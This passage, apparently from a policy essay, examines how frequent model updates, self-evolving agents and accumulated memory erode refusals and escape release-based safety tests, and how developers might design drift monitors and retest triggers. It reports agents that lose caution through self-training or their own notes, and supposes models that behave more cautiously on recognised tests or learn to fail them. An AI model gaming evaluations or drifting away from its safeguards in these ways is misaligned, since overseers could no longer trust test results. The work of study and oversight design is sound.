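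Safety did not always decline steadily, either. In one order of updates, Mistral's harmful compliance reached 72.9% after two rounds and fell to 57.9% after the third, still above its starting level. The number of updates since the last test is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model's refusals have changed.

Ordinary users might have liked the less safe models better. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also gave the models harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question containing an alarming word. On the harder of two tests, the original Llama wrongly refused 72.4% of these requests, and after ordinary training it refused 12.3%. Someone who judged the update by user satisfaction, as in an A/B test, could easily have called it an improvement.

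The researchers then tried two ways of preserving safety. In both, they mixed 500 safety examples into each round: 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that look suspicious. One method trained the model on good answers to these requests, which were refusals for the harmful ones and help for the others. The other trained it to keep its outputs on the same material close to those of the original model. Training tries to reduce a total error, which in this experiment was:

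total error = error on the new task + β × error on the supplied answers + α × distance from the original model's outputs

Setting α and β to 0 or 1 turns each method off or on. The table gives the average results after all three tasks. "Wrongly refused" refers to the harder test of harmless requests.

| Training | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests wrongly refused | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests wrongly refused |
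|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 5.8% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| New tasks only | 33.5% | 12.3% | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| With supplied answers (β = 1, α = 0) | 1.2% | 77.2% | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Staying close to the original (β = 0, α = 1) | 4.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Both (β = 1, α = 1) | 1.1% | 72.3% | 7.4% | 61.5% |

The rows with only one method average three of the task orders, and the other trained rows average all six.

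Safety erosion is thus avoidable, at least on these tests. Staying close to the original model mostly preserved its level of safety, which was good for Llama and poor for Mistral. Supplying answers made Mistral much safer, but it then refused about two-thirds of the harmless requests. A developer using this method would still need to test each new model, because a safeguard might fail or might make the model refuse too many harmless requests.

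For someone in Cursor's position, the scores on the new tasks may be the most worrying part. Mistral's average score for code completion stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under every kind of training, while its harmful compliance ranged from about 1% to nearly 70%. A regression test of coding ability would have passed all of these models without detecting the difference in harmful compliance.

Measurements inside the model were not much better as a guide to safety. Researchers have linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's internal activity, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado scored how closely this direction still matched the original, with 1 meaning no change. In three of the task orders, the score was 0.737 for the Mistral model trained only on new tasks and 0.718 for the one trained with supplied answers. The first model answered 69.6% of harmful requests and the second answered 1.0%.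 Their scores were close even though one had become less safe than the original and the other safer.

Other training has left refusals intact. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model only when an automatic check confirms its answer, such as the result of a maths problem. The method also limits how far the model may move from its starting point. Models trained this way on maths and coding kept their safeguards across five safety benchmarks, and some improved.

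This is good news for developers who use such training to improve models' reasoning. It is less reassuring about learning from users, because a thumbs-up or a kept edit shows that someone approved of an answer, not that the answer is correct, and this kind of signal went wrong with GPT-4o.

The percentages from these small models can't be assumed to hold for commercial ones. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are much smaller than the leading models, and the researchers trained them on narrow tasks with none of a large company's other safeguards. OpenAI's ordinary updates combine many rewards and go through safety tests before launch. Developers of commercial models probably still need to measure refusals after an update, because neither harmless training data nor a good score on the new task was enough to predict refusals in the small models.

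### Training that spreads, and models that train themselves

An update can also change a model's behavior on subjects the training didn't cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They chose the insecure examples on purpose, so the result doesn't show how likely ordinary feedback is to have the same effect. But CodeBot's users will sometimes accept insecure code without noticing the flaw, so a developer that trains on accepted code would be wise to test the model on more than programming.

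In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves, looking for harm that nobody had put into the training data. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. The researchers ran this method for 200 training steps and checked the model's safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually.

Another agent, which operates a computer by itself, lost more specific habits. Before it trained itself, it refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing websites, which try to steal users' details. Afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites. The training concentrated on tasks the agent had recently failed, and no part of it was intended to weaken the agent's caution.

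The Absolute-Zero result seems to conflict with the finding that rewards for checkable answers preserve safety, since coding problems are a standard example of tasks with checkable answers. The starting points may explain part of the difference. Several of the Absolute-Zero models began as base models, which have not had the usual post-training in refusing, so they had less tendency to refuse, and that tendency may have been easier to weaken. But Shao and colleagues also found a decline in an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger model that had received that training. The studies give no simple rule for deciding which kinds of update are safe enough to leave untested.

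### Frozen weights and a growing memory

A system can change even if its developer does none of this training. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues kept the weights fixed and had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through three rounds of real software problems. After each round, the agent wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then gave it requests for malicious code, first without these notes and then with them.

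The agent's notes were advice on fixing software, drawn from its own work, and no attacker had altered them. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6% when the agent had the notes.

The first finding about CodeBot, that it refuses to write malware, is the kind that stopped being true in this case. Unlike in the drift described earlier, where users gradually teach a model to give way, the agent here became less careful through ordinary work with harmless material. The developer can at least delete the notes.

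A second experiment tested whether memory could lead a model to repeat actions that had succeeded before, even when they would harm someone. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included a history of actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. For example, a customer-service agent whose past refunds had earned high ratings might offer a refund that nobody had asked for. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had succeeded before but harmed the interests of the user or the business. GPT-5 did so least often.

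The researchers wrote those histories by hand, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often this happens to real customers. But they got similar results when they simulated whole conversations and let the memories build up. *MemEvoBench* (2026) is a broader test that uses misleading memories, unreliable tool results and biased feedback, and covers 36 types of risk. Safety again fell substantially, and standing instructions to the model were not enough to prevent it.

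Agents can also accumulate tools. When Shao and colleagues let agents write and reuse their own tools, the tools had potential security holes in more than 76% of cases. The agents also failed to spot and reject malicious outside tools nearly 93% of the time. The third finding about CodeBot was that it writes code that follows standard security guidelines. If CodeBot builds up a private library over several months, a test of its first-day code won't cover the faults it has since stored and keeps reusing.

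### Willingness and ability

Most of these studies measure willingness, meaning whether a model answers a request it should refuse. Safety frameworks base their capability thresholds on ability, such as whether the answer would help someone build a weapon. An update can change either without changing the other.

With its notes, the Qwen agent failed to refuse 45.6% of the requests for malicious code, but the attacks succeeded in only 20.6% of cases. In roughly a quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced a successful attack. The judge that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used similarly decided whether an answer was harmful, but could not test whether a recipe for a dangerous chemical would work in a laboratory.

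The two kinds of test result therefore stop holding for different reasons. Suppose evaluators in January tested a version of CodeBot that hardly ever refuses and found that it could carry out simple cyberattacks but not advanced ones. If later updates only weaken CodeBot's refusals, that finding about its ability still holds, because the tested version hardly ever refused anyway, but the finding that its safeguards are adequate no longer does. If the updates instead make CodeBot better at hacking and leave its refusals alone, the ability finding no longer holds. The safeguard finding still does, though stronger abilities may also call for stronger safeguards.

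Training after release can change scores on ordinary tasks. In the three-task experiment, Mistral's score for completing code rose from 9.8 to about 54, and Llama's from 7.3 to about 53. Some of this gain probably came from learning the expected form of an answer, because both models could already write code. Similarly, a sudden rise on a test of hacking skill might mean that the model had learned to hack, or that it had learned to show evaluators an ability it already had. The risk to the people it might attack would be much the same in both cases.

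The concern that models could learn dangerous knowledge in service is based more on argument than on measurement. Some developers filter hazardous material, such as certain biology papers, out of the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a model that learns in service could pick this material up from its users. A developer could screen what the model learns from, but a malicious user could supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time, which would be harder to detect than a complete set of training data submitted at once. A present-day model can also read a hazardous paper that someone gives it, but it can only work with a limited amount at a time, and without a memory it starts again in the next conversation.

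The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show how much a model would learn from scattered conversations, or whether that would bring it near a capability threshold. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same tests of dangerous ability on checkpoints from before and after a long period of learning, with the same tools and the same effort to draw the ability out. None of the studies discussed here made this comparison.

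### Is it too early to worry?

The largest developers still appear to serve models with frozen weights, even when they update which checkpoint a model name refers to. Rules for models that learn in service may therefore be premature. They could also turn out badly, because nobody yet knows what form such learning will take in the most capable models.

Cursor's experience supports this, despite its five-hour cycle. Cassano explained that live training was inefficient and couldn't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback. Composer 2 got most of its ability before release. Cursor started from Kimi 2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, trained it further on a huge amount of code, and then gave it many simulated tasks. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, called the live training a "cherry on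 top". So in the best-documented case of learning from users, a full test at each major release would have caught most of the growth in ability.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also says companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a model whose weights can drift without limit. They might instead keep such models for their own staff and a few trusted partners, and release frozen snapshots as often as they can test them properly. Customers would then get frequent updates, each with its own test results, much as they do now.

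That outcome depends on competition. If developers of open models release systems that learn without limit, and these prove much more useful, the larger companies may feel they have to follow. Cursor, once a small company working apart from the frontier, now belongs to SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok. The purchase was completed on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in July that Grok 4.5 was trained alongside Cursor. Cassano had complained of having tens of thousands of training chips when the big laboratories had millions, but after the sale Cursor (2026) expected access to the largest fleet in the world.

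It is unclear whether the live training continued after the purchase. In November 2026 the menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer. The training may have ended with Composer or moved to another model. Musk has also promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.20, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on a blog for Tesla owners. The post suggests that xAI had adopted continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning, but this is a guess, and the weekly updates could also be conventionally trained checkpoints.

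The objection that these concerns are premature is strongest against the claim that public models are now acquiring dangerous capabilities from their users, since no case described here shows that happening. It is a much weaker reason to trust old test results, because models can change without weights that learn continuously. GPT-4o changed through an ordinary replacement, Grok through its instructions, and the Qwen agent through its notes.

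It also offers little reassurance about models that only a developer's staff can use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can invent whole new fields of knowledge but thinks they would have to keep updating their weights to do so. If Byrnes is right, the first models to learn without limit may work on hard research problems inside AI companies, where neither customers nor public A/B tests would detect a change in behaviour.

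## Why can many small updates escape a release-based trigger?

Suppose CodeBot's developer now changes the weights every five hours, matching Cursor's cycle. That comes to 144 updates a month, and to between 430 and 880 in the three to six months between two reports on Anthropic's schedule. CodeBot completed 50% of a set of hacking tasks in its last full round of tests, and each update adds 0.1 percentage points to that score. The developer treats a gain of 5 points as material, and its framework calls for a new full round of tests after any gain of that size.

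### Choosing the baseline

The rule is incomplete until the developer decides which version to compare each update with. If it compares each update with the one before, the difference is 0.1 points every time and the trigger never fires. After three months CodeBot would complete 93% of the tasks, and the developer would have followed its rule throughout. If the developer instead compares each update with the last fully tested version, the difference reaches 5 points after 50 updates, which takes a little over ten days.

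Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug may be approved even though it is slightly worse than the existing one, the next may be slightly worse than that, and so on. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They scored each version on the share of sick patients it flagged and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update could lose up to 5 points on one measure and still be approved if it improved the other. The simulated maker submitted versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update looked acceptable compared with the last approved version, but by the end both measures were significantly worse than at the start.

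Comparing each update only with the first version also failed. In another simulation, where the software improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and recovered, this policy did about as badly as approving everything, because a version that had lost most of its gains could still beat the original. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each update with every version approved so far. For CodeBot's hacking score, where the danger is a rise, the last fully tested version is a good enough baseline. Its refusal rate needs the stricter comparison with every approved version. If CodeBot refused 80% of malware requests in January and 95% in March, it could fall back to 80% in April and still match the January baseline.

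Of the three large developers, Google DeepMind has the clearest baseline. It compares a later version with the last checkpoint that went through a full critical capability assessment, so a quick check cannot move the baseline forward. If the company were measuring hacking, CodeBot would reach the 5-point mark on schedule. But the comparisons use a model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. The company may add quick versions of its dangerous-capability tests, but it doesn't promise to. An assistant that improved at hacking faster than at everything else might therefore pass the quick check.

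Anthropic in effect compares a newly deployed public model with the most capable model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. If CodeBot started 30 points below that model, it would need 350 updates, or 73 days, to get 5 points above it. This is reasonable as long as the analysis of the stronger model also fits CodeBot's users and safeguards. But any public analysis can move this baseline, even without a full round of tests. If a developer published a short risk note on CodeBot every week, the public would have the notes, but CodeBot would gain only 3.4 points between them and the trigger would never fire.

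OpenAI measures models against fixed capability thresholds, which small updates cannot move. The difficulty is noticing that a model has come close to one. OpenAI has a clause covering incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains, but it doesn't specify which version to measure the gain from. If the baseline is the previous update, the clause never applies to CodeBot. Even if the baseline is an older version, a developer that had forecast 0.1 points per update could argue that it expected a total gain of 5 points.

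Anthropic's retired policy and the EU's Code both tie the comparison to a fully assessed model, so the better wording already exists.

### How many questions it takes to see 5 points

In practice, the developer can only estimate CodeBot's true score, which the example has so far treated as known. The estimate depends on the questions in the test and on chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. On a test of a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap between two models is often small enough to be due to chance, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results.

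Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. In simplified form:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the change the developer wants to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores on a question. The two z values set the error rates. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and an 80% chance of catching a real change, and the square of their sum is 7.85. When a version answers about half the questions correctly, its score on a single question has a variance of 0.25. If each version gets separate questions, the two variances add, so V is 0.5. Detecting a 5-point change then takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 independent questions per version.

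The number of questions needed grows with the square of the precision. The developer would need about 3.9 million questions per version to detect the 0.1 points that one update adds. Comparing each update with the one before is therefore impractical, even for a developer that wants to find the change.

Tests of dangerous abilities may have far fewer than 1,570 tasks, because experts have to write them and each may take a long time to run. With 100 independent tasks, the developer could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more. CodeBot would take 41 days to gain that much, so the smaller test would delay the trigger from ten days to 41.

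Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured the smallest behavioral shifts that tests could detect in two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One test measured whether a model would take options that expanded its own resources, and another whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each test had 30 questions, each phrased six ways. In comparisons where little had changed, the smallest shift these tests could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 points. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

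Developers can detect smaller changes with the questions they already have. The simplest method is to give both versions the same questions and analyse the difference on each one, so that the difficulty of the questions matters less. If the tested CodeBot and the current one get different results on 20% of the tasks, V falls from 0.5 to about 0.2, and about 620 questions are enough to detect a 5-point change. Asking each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5.

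Related questions make a test result less certain than it appears. Miller found that when many questions concern the same passage of text, the true uncertainty could be three times the usual estimate. Similarly, 200 hacking tasks built on ten vulnerable systems would give the developer less information than 200 unrelated tasks.

The developer should also rerun the baseline alongside each new version instead of relying on the January score. In Kaplan's results, the unmodified Qwen model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. With a 5-point trigger, that variation could cause a false alarm or hide most of a real gain.

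### Testing 144 times a month

Suppose the developer can afford 1,570 questions for every update. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured a grading cost of about $0.0016 per short answer, using a strong model as the grader. At that rate, grading would cost roughly $2.50 per update and $350 a month. Generating the answers costs extra, and tasks that take an agent hours would cost far more.

The larger problem is false alarms. Even if CodeBot stopped changing, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off about seven times in 144 attempts. Each alarm would require a full round of tests, which takes weeks. A team that gets seven false alarms a month will probably start to ignore them and may then miss a real one.

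Li found a similar problem in a common method of monitoring AI products, where a 5% significance test is repeated on the most recent scores each time a new score arrives. In experiments where nothing changed, the method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

A crude remedy is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the 144 tests. Each test then requires much stronger evidence to raise an alarm, and the number of questions per version rises from 1,570 to about 3,900. Sequential tests are usually better, because they let the developer check the evidence after every question while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

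Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed one that compares a current model with a fixed baseline. The test treats evidence of a change as the winnings of a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, both models answer, and a scoring program rates the two answers. The wealth then changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

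The baseline's score is b and the current model's is b′. The function φ is the betting strategy, a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how the two models' scores differ. The tolerance ε allows for changes too small to matter. The developer declares that the model has changed when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. With no tolerance, if each prompt multiplied the wealth by 1.1, the wealth would reach 20 after 32 prompts.

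The betting limits false alarms. If the two models differ by no more than the tolerance, no strategy can expect to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the developer checks. The same reasoning should extend to a series of CodeBot checkpoints if the prompts are fresh. The total risk of a false alarm across all 144 updates could then be kept to 5%.

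Richter and colleagues tried the test on small open models after removing their safety training by fine-tuning, with toxic language as the behaviour to detect. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered checkpoints within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered ones. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

CodeBot would be a harder case. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the simplest model of monitoring, in which scores follow one pattern until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. CodeBot has no such moment, and its first few updates differ so little from the baseline that they provide almost no evidence. While the change remains within the tolerance, the gambler also tends to lose money, which delays any later alarm.

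The supply of fresh prompts also limits testing. Chan warns that a model that keeps learning may adapt to tests that evaluators repeat, especially if the results feed back into its training. CodeBot's hacking score could then rise because it had learned the test, or stay flat because it had learned to fail it. Changes in what users ask for are also a problem. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the standard corrections for repeatedly testing updates hold only if the data come from the same source and don't shift over time.

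The grader can change too, since it is often another company's model, and the company may point the same name at a different version. Li's solution is a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The grader regularly rescores some of them. Because the answers and human scores stay the same, any shift in the results must come from the grader. When Li silently switched the grading model to another version, this method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. Without such a check, CodeBot's developer could order a month of testing because a supplier had updated the grading model.

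### Changes that a bigger test would miss

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested how self-interested its answers were. With step-by-step reasoning on, as it is by default, the model gave the preferred answer 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on good advice, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. A much larger test with reasoning on would at best have confirmed a drift of a point or two. If CodeBot's developer tests it with reasoning on and later shortens the reasoning to save money, users could encounter a change that no earlier test had detected.

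Combining results can hide a change in the same way. In an early run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the scores for two of them did. A developer therefore needs a separate test for each danger, which raises both the cost of testing and the chance of a false alarm.

These models were small, and Kaplan deliberately chose harmful training data, so the effect may not be the same size in CodeBot. But a trigger can respond only to changes that the developer's tests can detect.

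### What the slow tests add

Automated tests can keep up with CodeBot's updates, as Cursor showed by running its own before each deployment. Under OpenAI's governance framework, passing some of these tests can help rule out a new level of danger, but failing them doesn't prove that the model has reached it. To find out whether it has, OpenAI uses slower deep dives, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to misuse the model.

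Some thresholds call for human studies. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. The most direct test is an uplift study, which compares how people with the model and people without it do on the same task. More computing power won't make the participants work faster. OpenAI doesn't say how long this kind of testing takes, but other documented figures give a rough idea.

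| Check | Documented time | CodeBot updates in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's automated tests | Within a five-hour cycle | At most 1 |
| OpenAI's further tests of Astra after the first warning | 25 days | 120 |
| Evaluations under the EU's Code, for most risks and methods | At least 20 business days | About 134 |
| Anthropic's retired comprehensive assessment | About a month | About 144 |
| Outside review of an Anthropic Risk Report | 30 days (requested) | 144 |

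The last row shows the time Anthropic allows for comments on a written report. Any new experiments by the reviewers would have to fit within that time or add to it. The Code's figure covers most evaluation methods, so it comes closest to a general estimate for expert red-teaming and human studies.

Suppose the trigger works perfectly and fires when CodeBot completes 55% of the tasks. The developer saves that checkpoint and spends 30 days on a full assessment while the updates continue. When the results arrive, they apply to the saved checkpoint, but users have a model that completes 69% of the tasks.

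A developer can allow for this by acting early. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that it gets a warning before a model can reach the critical level between two full assessments. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or adjust the thresholds. The gap that a developer needs is roughly:

margin = daily gain × (days between checks + days for the full assessment) + measurement error

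CodeBot gains 0.48 points a day. With weekly checks, a 30-day assessment and an allowance of 3.5 points for measurement error, the developer would have to start the full assessment about 21 points below the dangerous level. With daily checks and a one-day assessment, a margin of 4.5 points would be enough. Most of the 21-point margin is therefore needed because the checks are infrequent and the assessment is long. Even that margin is only enough if progress is steady, since a sudden jump could use it all up in one update.

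### What better drafting can fix

Some of these failures come from a framework's wording and can be fixed without new science. A framework can name the last fully tested version as the baseline, count all changes since then, and prevent a short note or a quick test from resetting the baseline. This alone would make CodeBot's trigger fire on day ten instead of never. For safeguards, the framework can require a comparison with the best level the developer has relied on. It can also limit false alarms across a whole series of updates instead of for each test.

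A framework's wording also affects who benefits from uncertainty in test results. If it requires new tests only when evidence shows a material gain, an imprecise test favours the developer. The developer could treat any measured gain below about 3.5 points as noise with 1,570 questions per version, and could dismiss a gain of nearly 14 points with 100.

A framework could instead require developers to show that an update is acceptable, as Feng and colleagues' scheme does for makers of medical software. CodeBot's developer would then have to show that the true gain was below 5 points. With 1,570 questions, it could do so only if the measured gain was under about 2 points. With 100 questions, even a measured gain of zero would not be enough, so the developer would have a reason to build a better test. However, some harmless updates would trigger a full assessment.

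Other failures would remain however the clause was worded. A clause can require 1,570 independent hacking tasks, but experts still have to write them and replace the ones that CodeBot has learned. Better statistics can reduce the number of tasks needed, but the tasks still have to be good. A clause can also require an uplift study within five hours, but nobody could carry one out that quickly. As long as the full assessment takes a month, a developer that finds a material change has to either hold back its updates until the assessment is finished or let people use versions it won't cover.

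## What should trigger a new test, and what should count as a new version?

Developers usually settle both questions at once, by giving a model a new name and testing it. For a model that changes every few hours, it makes more sense to separate them. Every change can have its own identifier, since assigning one takes almost no effort. But a full round of tests takes weeks, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which changes justify one.

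### Seven possible triggers

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, that any developer may copy. It combines most of the triggers that companies have adopted, though METR does not recommend it as a safe standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested similar triggers for AI in medical devices. The table compares the main candidate triggers. Its entries for Naver, Magic and Amazon are based on their policies as METR quoted them in December 2025.

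| Trigger | What the developer measures | What it misses | How to stay just below it | Who has proposed or adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Days since the last full test | A sudden change between tests | Put the biggest update into service the day after a test | Naver, Anthropic until February 2026, METR's template |
| Training compute | Computing used since the last test | Gains from better prompts or tools | Use a more efficient training method, unless the measure adjusts for it | Anthropic until February 2026, METR's template |
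| New data | The amount or kind of new training material | How much the model learned from it | Stop just short of the limit, or classify the data as harmless | The FDA, for medical devices |
| Capability gain | Scores on chosen tests | Weaker refusals, and abilities outside the tests | Test with poor prompts or tools | Google DeepMind, Magic, Amazon, METR's template |
| Distance from the tested model | Differences in weights, answers or internal activity | Rare but dangerous changes | Choose a measure that barely moves | The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
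| New tools or permissions | What the model can reach or do | Changes in the weights | Split a large permission into small ones | OpenAI, METR's template |
| Incidents | Serious harm and near misses | Harm that nobody reports | Define "serious" narrowly | The EU's Code, METR's template |

A time limit is the hardest of these triggers to dispute, because nobody has to measure the model to know that a test is due. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, and sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. A fixed schedule works best as a backstop for changes the other triggers miss.

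Under METR's template, a developer runs quick tests each time effective compute doubles, a lower threshold than the fourfold increase in Anthropic's old policy. Even a doubling is far too high a threshold for small updates. Suppose each CodeBot update uses a ten-thousandth of the compute that went into the original training, and the training method doesn't improve. CodeBot would need 10,000 updates, or nearly six years, to double its total compute. If its score on the hacking tasks rose by 0.1 points per update, it would complete all of them after 500 updates, in its fourth month. A threshold of 1% of the original compute would trigger a test after 100 updates, or about three weeks.

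The amount of new data is easy to count but a poor guide to its effect. In the experiment on successive fine-tuning, the same science questions weakened Llama's refusals much more when they came last than when they came first. The kind of data may be a better trigger. A developer could require a test whenever the training material includes even a small amount of virology or methods of attacking computers. Similarly, in the August 2025 edition of METR's template, a company may check customers' identities if their prompts or fine-tuning data could substantially increase a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons.

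A measured capability gain is the trigger most closely tied to risk, but the details of the test matter. Magic, which develops coding models, promised to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. A fixed score triggers testing only once, however much the model improves afterwards. Amazon promises to retest deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully improve their abilities, so it has to predict the gain before measuring it. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on a benchmark than another company's model that is definitely below that threshold. This saves work for a company behind the frontier, but the presumption is sound only if the benchmark measures the danger in question.

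New tools and permissions are the easiest changes to notice, because somebody has to grant them. Under METR's template, developers run quick tests before a model becomes available to new teams, gets new tools, or runs significant internal operations. But CodeBot's developer could grant access to files one month, to the network the next and to a payment account after that. Each step might seem minor, and the quick tests might never cover the combination unless the developer counts every permission added since the last full assessment.

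An incident is a late warning, but it can reveal a danger that no test covered. METR's triggers include near misses and incidents involving similar models, so the developer would have to reassess CodeBot after a comparable assistant had helped with a serious attack. They also include evidence that test results no longer predict behaviour in real use. If staff discovered that CodeBot recognised test questions and answered them more cautiously, the developer would have to reconsider its earlier results, even if the scores hadn't changed.

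### Drafting the clause

METR's template introduces its list of quick tests with the words "During development". Elsewhere in the template, risk assessment continues throughout a model's life and covers all later development from the same pre-training run. CodeBot's developer should therefore treat updates to CodeBot as development, but it could argue that development ended when CodeBot went on sale. Replacing "During development" with "Throughout the model's life" would remove the doubt.

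The timing of the full assessment closely follows the EU Code, including its exceptions. METR adds "configurations" to the changes that require one, which should cover a new system prompt or a different reasoning setting. California's SB 53 leaves developers to decide when a model has been "substantially modified". METR's template offers a possible criterion, which is whether a change materially undermines the developer's case for accepting the risks.

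METR leaves a space for developers to justify their choice of triggers, and gives few figures. CodeBot's developer might adapt the template like this:

> We run automated tests on the model in service every day. We begin a full assessment within six months of the last one. We begin sooner if the model's score on any test of dangerous capability has risen by 5 points, its refusal rate has fallen 3 points below the best rate we have relied on, updates have used 1% of the original training compute, or a serious incident or near miss, here or with a similar model, casts doubt on our assessment. We also complete a full assessment before giving the model a new tool or permission that could materially raise the risk. Except for refusals, we measure every change from the last fully assessed version, and quick tests do not reset the count.

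The figures are only examples, and a real developer would need evidence for them. The clause is harder to avoid than any single trigger because the developer has to stay below all the limits at once. For example, a more efficient training method would delay the compute trigger but not the capability trigger. The clause would also cause more false alarms than a single trigger. With CodeBot's steady gains, the capability trigger would apply first, after about ten days, and the compute trigger would matter only if the hacking tests missed a real change.

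### Drift bounds

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. The developer would choose a measure and set a limit, then retest the model or restore an earlier version if the model crossed that limit. The Initiative does not specify a measure or a limit, and describes the idea as not yet fully developed.

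The most obvious measure is the distance between the two sets of weights:

distance = √[(w₁′ − w₁)² + (w₂′ − w₂)² + …]

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of the tested model, and w₁′, w₂′ and so on are the current ones. A computer can calculate this distance for every update without asking the model any questions, but the distance doesn't measure risk. Suppose, as a simplification, that CodeBot refuses a request when an internal danger score exceeds 0.50. In January a request for attack code scored 0.51, so CodeBot refused it. A slight change in the weights could lower the score to 0.49, and CodeBot would then comply. The distance can also be large when every answer stays the same, as it could be if engineers rearranged the units inside a layer together with their connections.

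Comparing answers is better, but an average can hide the ones that matter. Suppose the developer gives both versions N prompts and scores the difference on each from 0 (the same answer) to 1 (the opposite decision):

average drift = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

If one prompt in 10,000 asks for attack code, and CodeBot goes from refusing all such requests to refusing none, the average drift is 0.0001. Even a limit of 0.01 would allow a change a hundred times as large. On a set that contains only requests for attack code, the drift would be 1. This is another reason to test each danger separately, with its own prompts and limit.

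It also has to keep those prompts out of training. One method that preserved refusals in small models trained them to stay close to the original model's answers on chosen examples. If CodeBot's developer did this with the same prompts it used to measure drift, the measured drift would stay low even if CodeBot's answers to other prompts changed a great deal.

The Initiative hopes researchers will eventually be able to look inside the model instead. If they could identify, say, 50 internal features that make CodeBot refuse, the developer could check them after every batch of updates and might see them weaken before CodeBot starts refusing less. The Initiative acknowledges that nobody yet has mature tools for tracking such features while a model learns. The one internal measure discussed earlier also gives reason for caution, since it barely distinguished a Mistral model that had become safer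 from one that had become less safe.

A developer also has to decide what to do when a model reaches the limit. Rolling back works well when one bad update causes a sudden jump, but it does little about slow drift. If CodeBot reaches a 5-point limit after 50 small updates, undoing the last one brings it back to 4.9 points, and the next update takes it to the limit again five hours later. The developer would have to pause the updates, change what CodeBot learns from, or run a full assessment.

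Two limits would give the developer time for the assessment. CodeBot gains about 14 points in 30 days, so a warning limit of 5 points and a hard limit of 20 would let the updates continue while evaluators work. If the assessment ran late, the developer would have to stop updating when CodeBot reached the hard limit. This is safe only if the January assessment showed that CodeBot would pose an acceptable risk at 70% on the hacking tasks, not just at the 50% it scored then.

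### An identifier for every change

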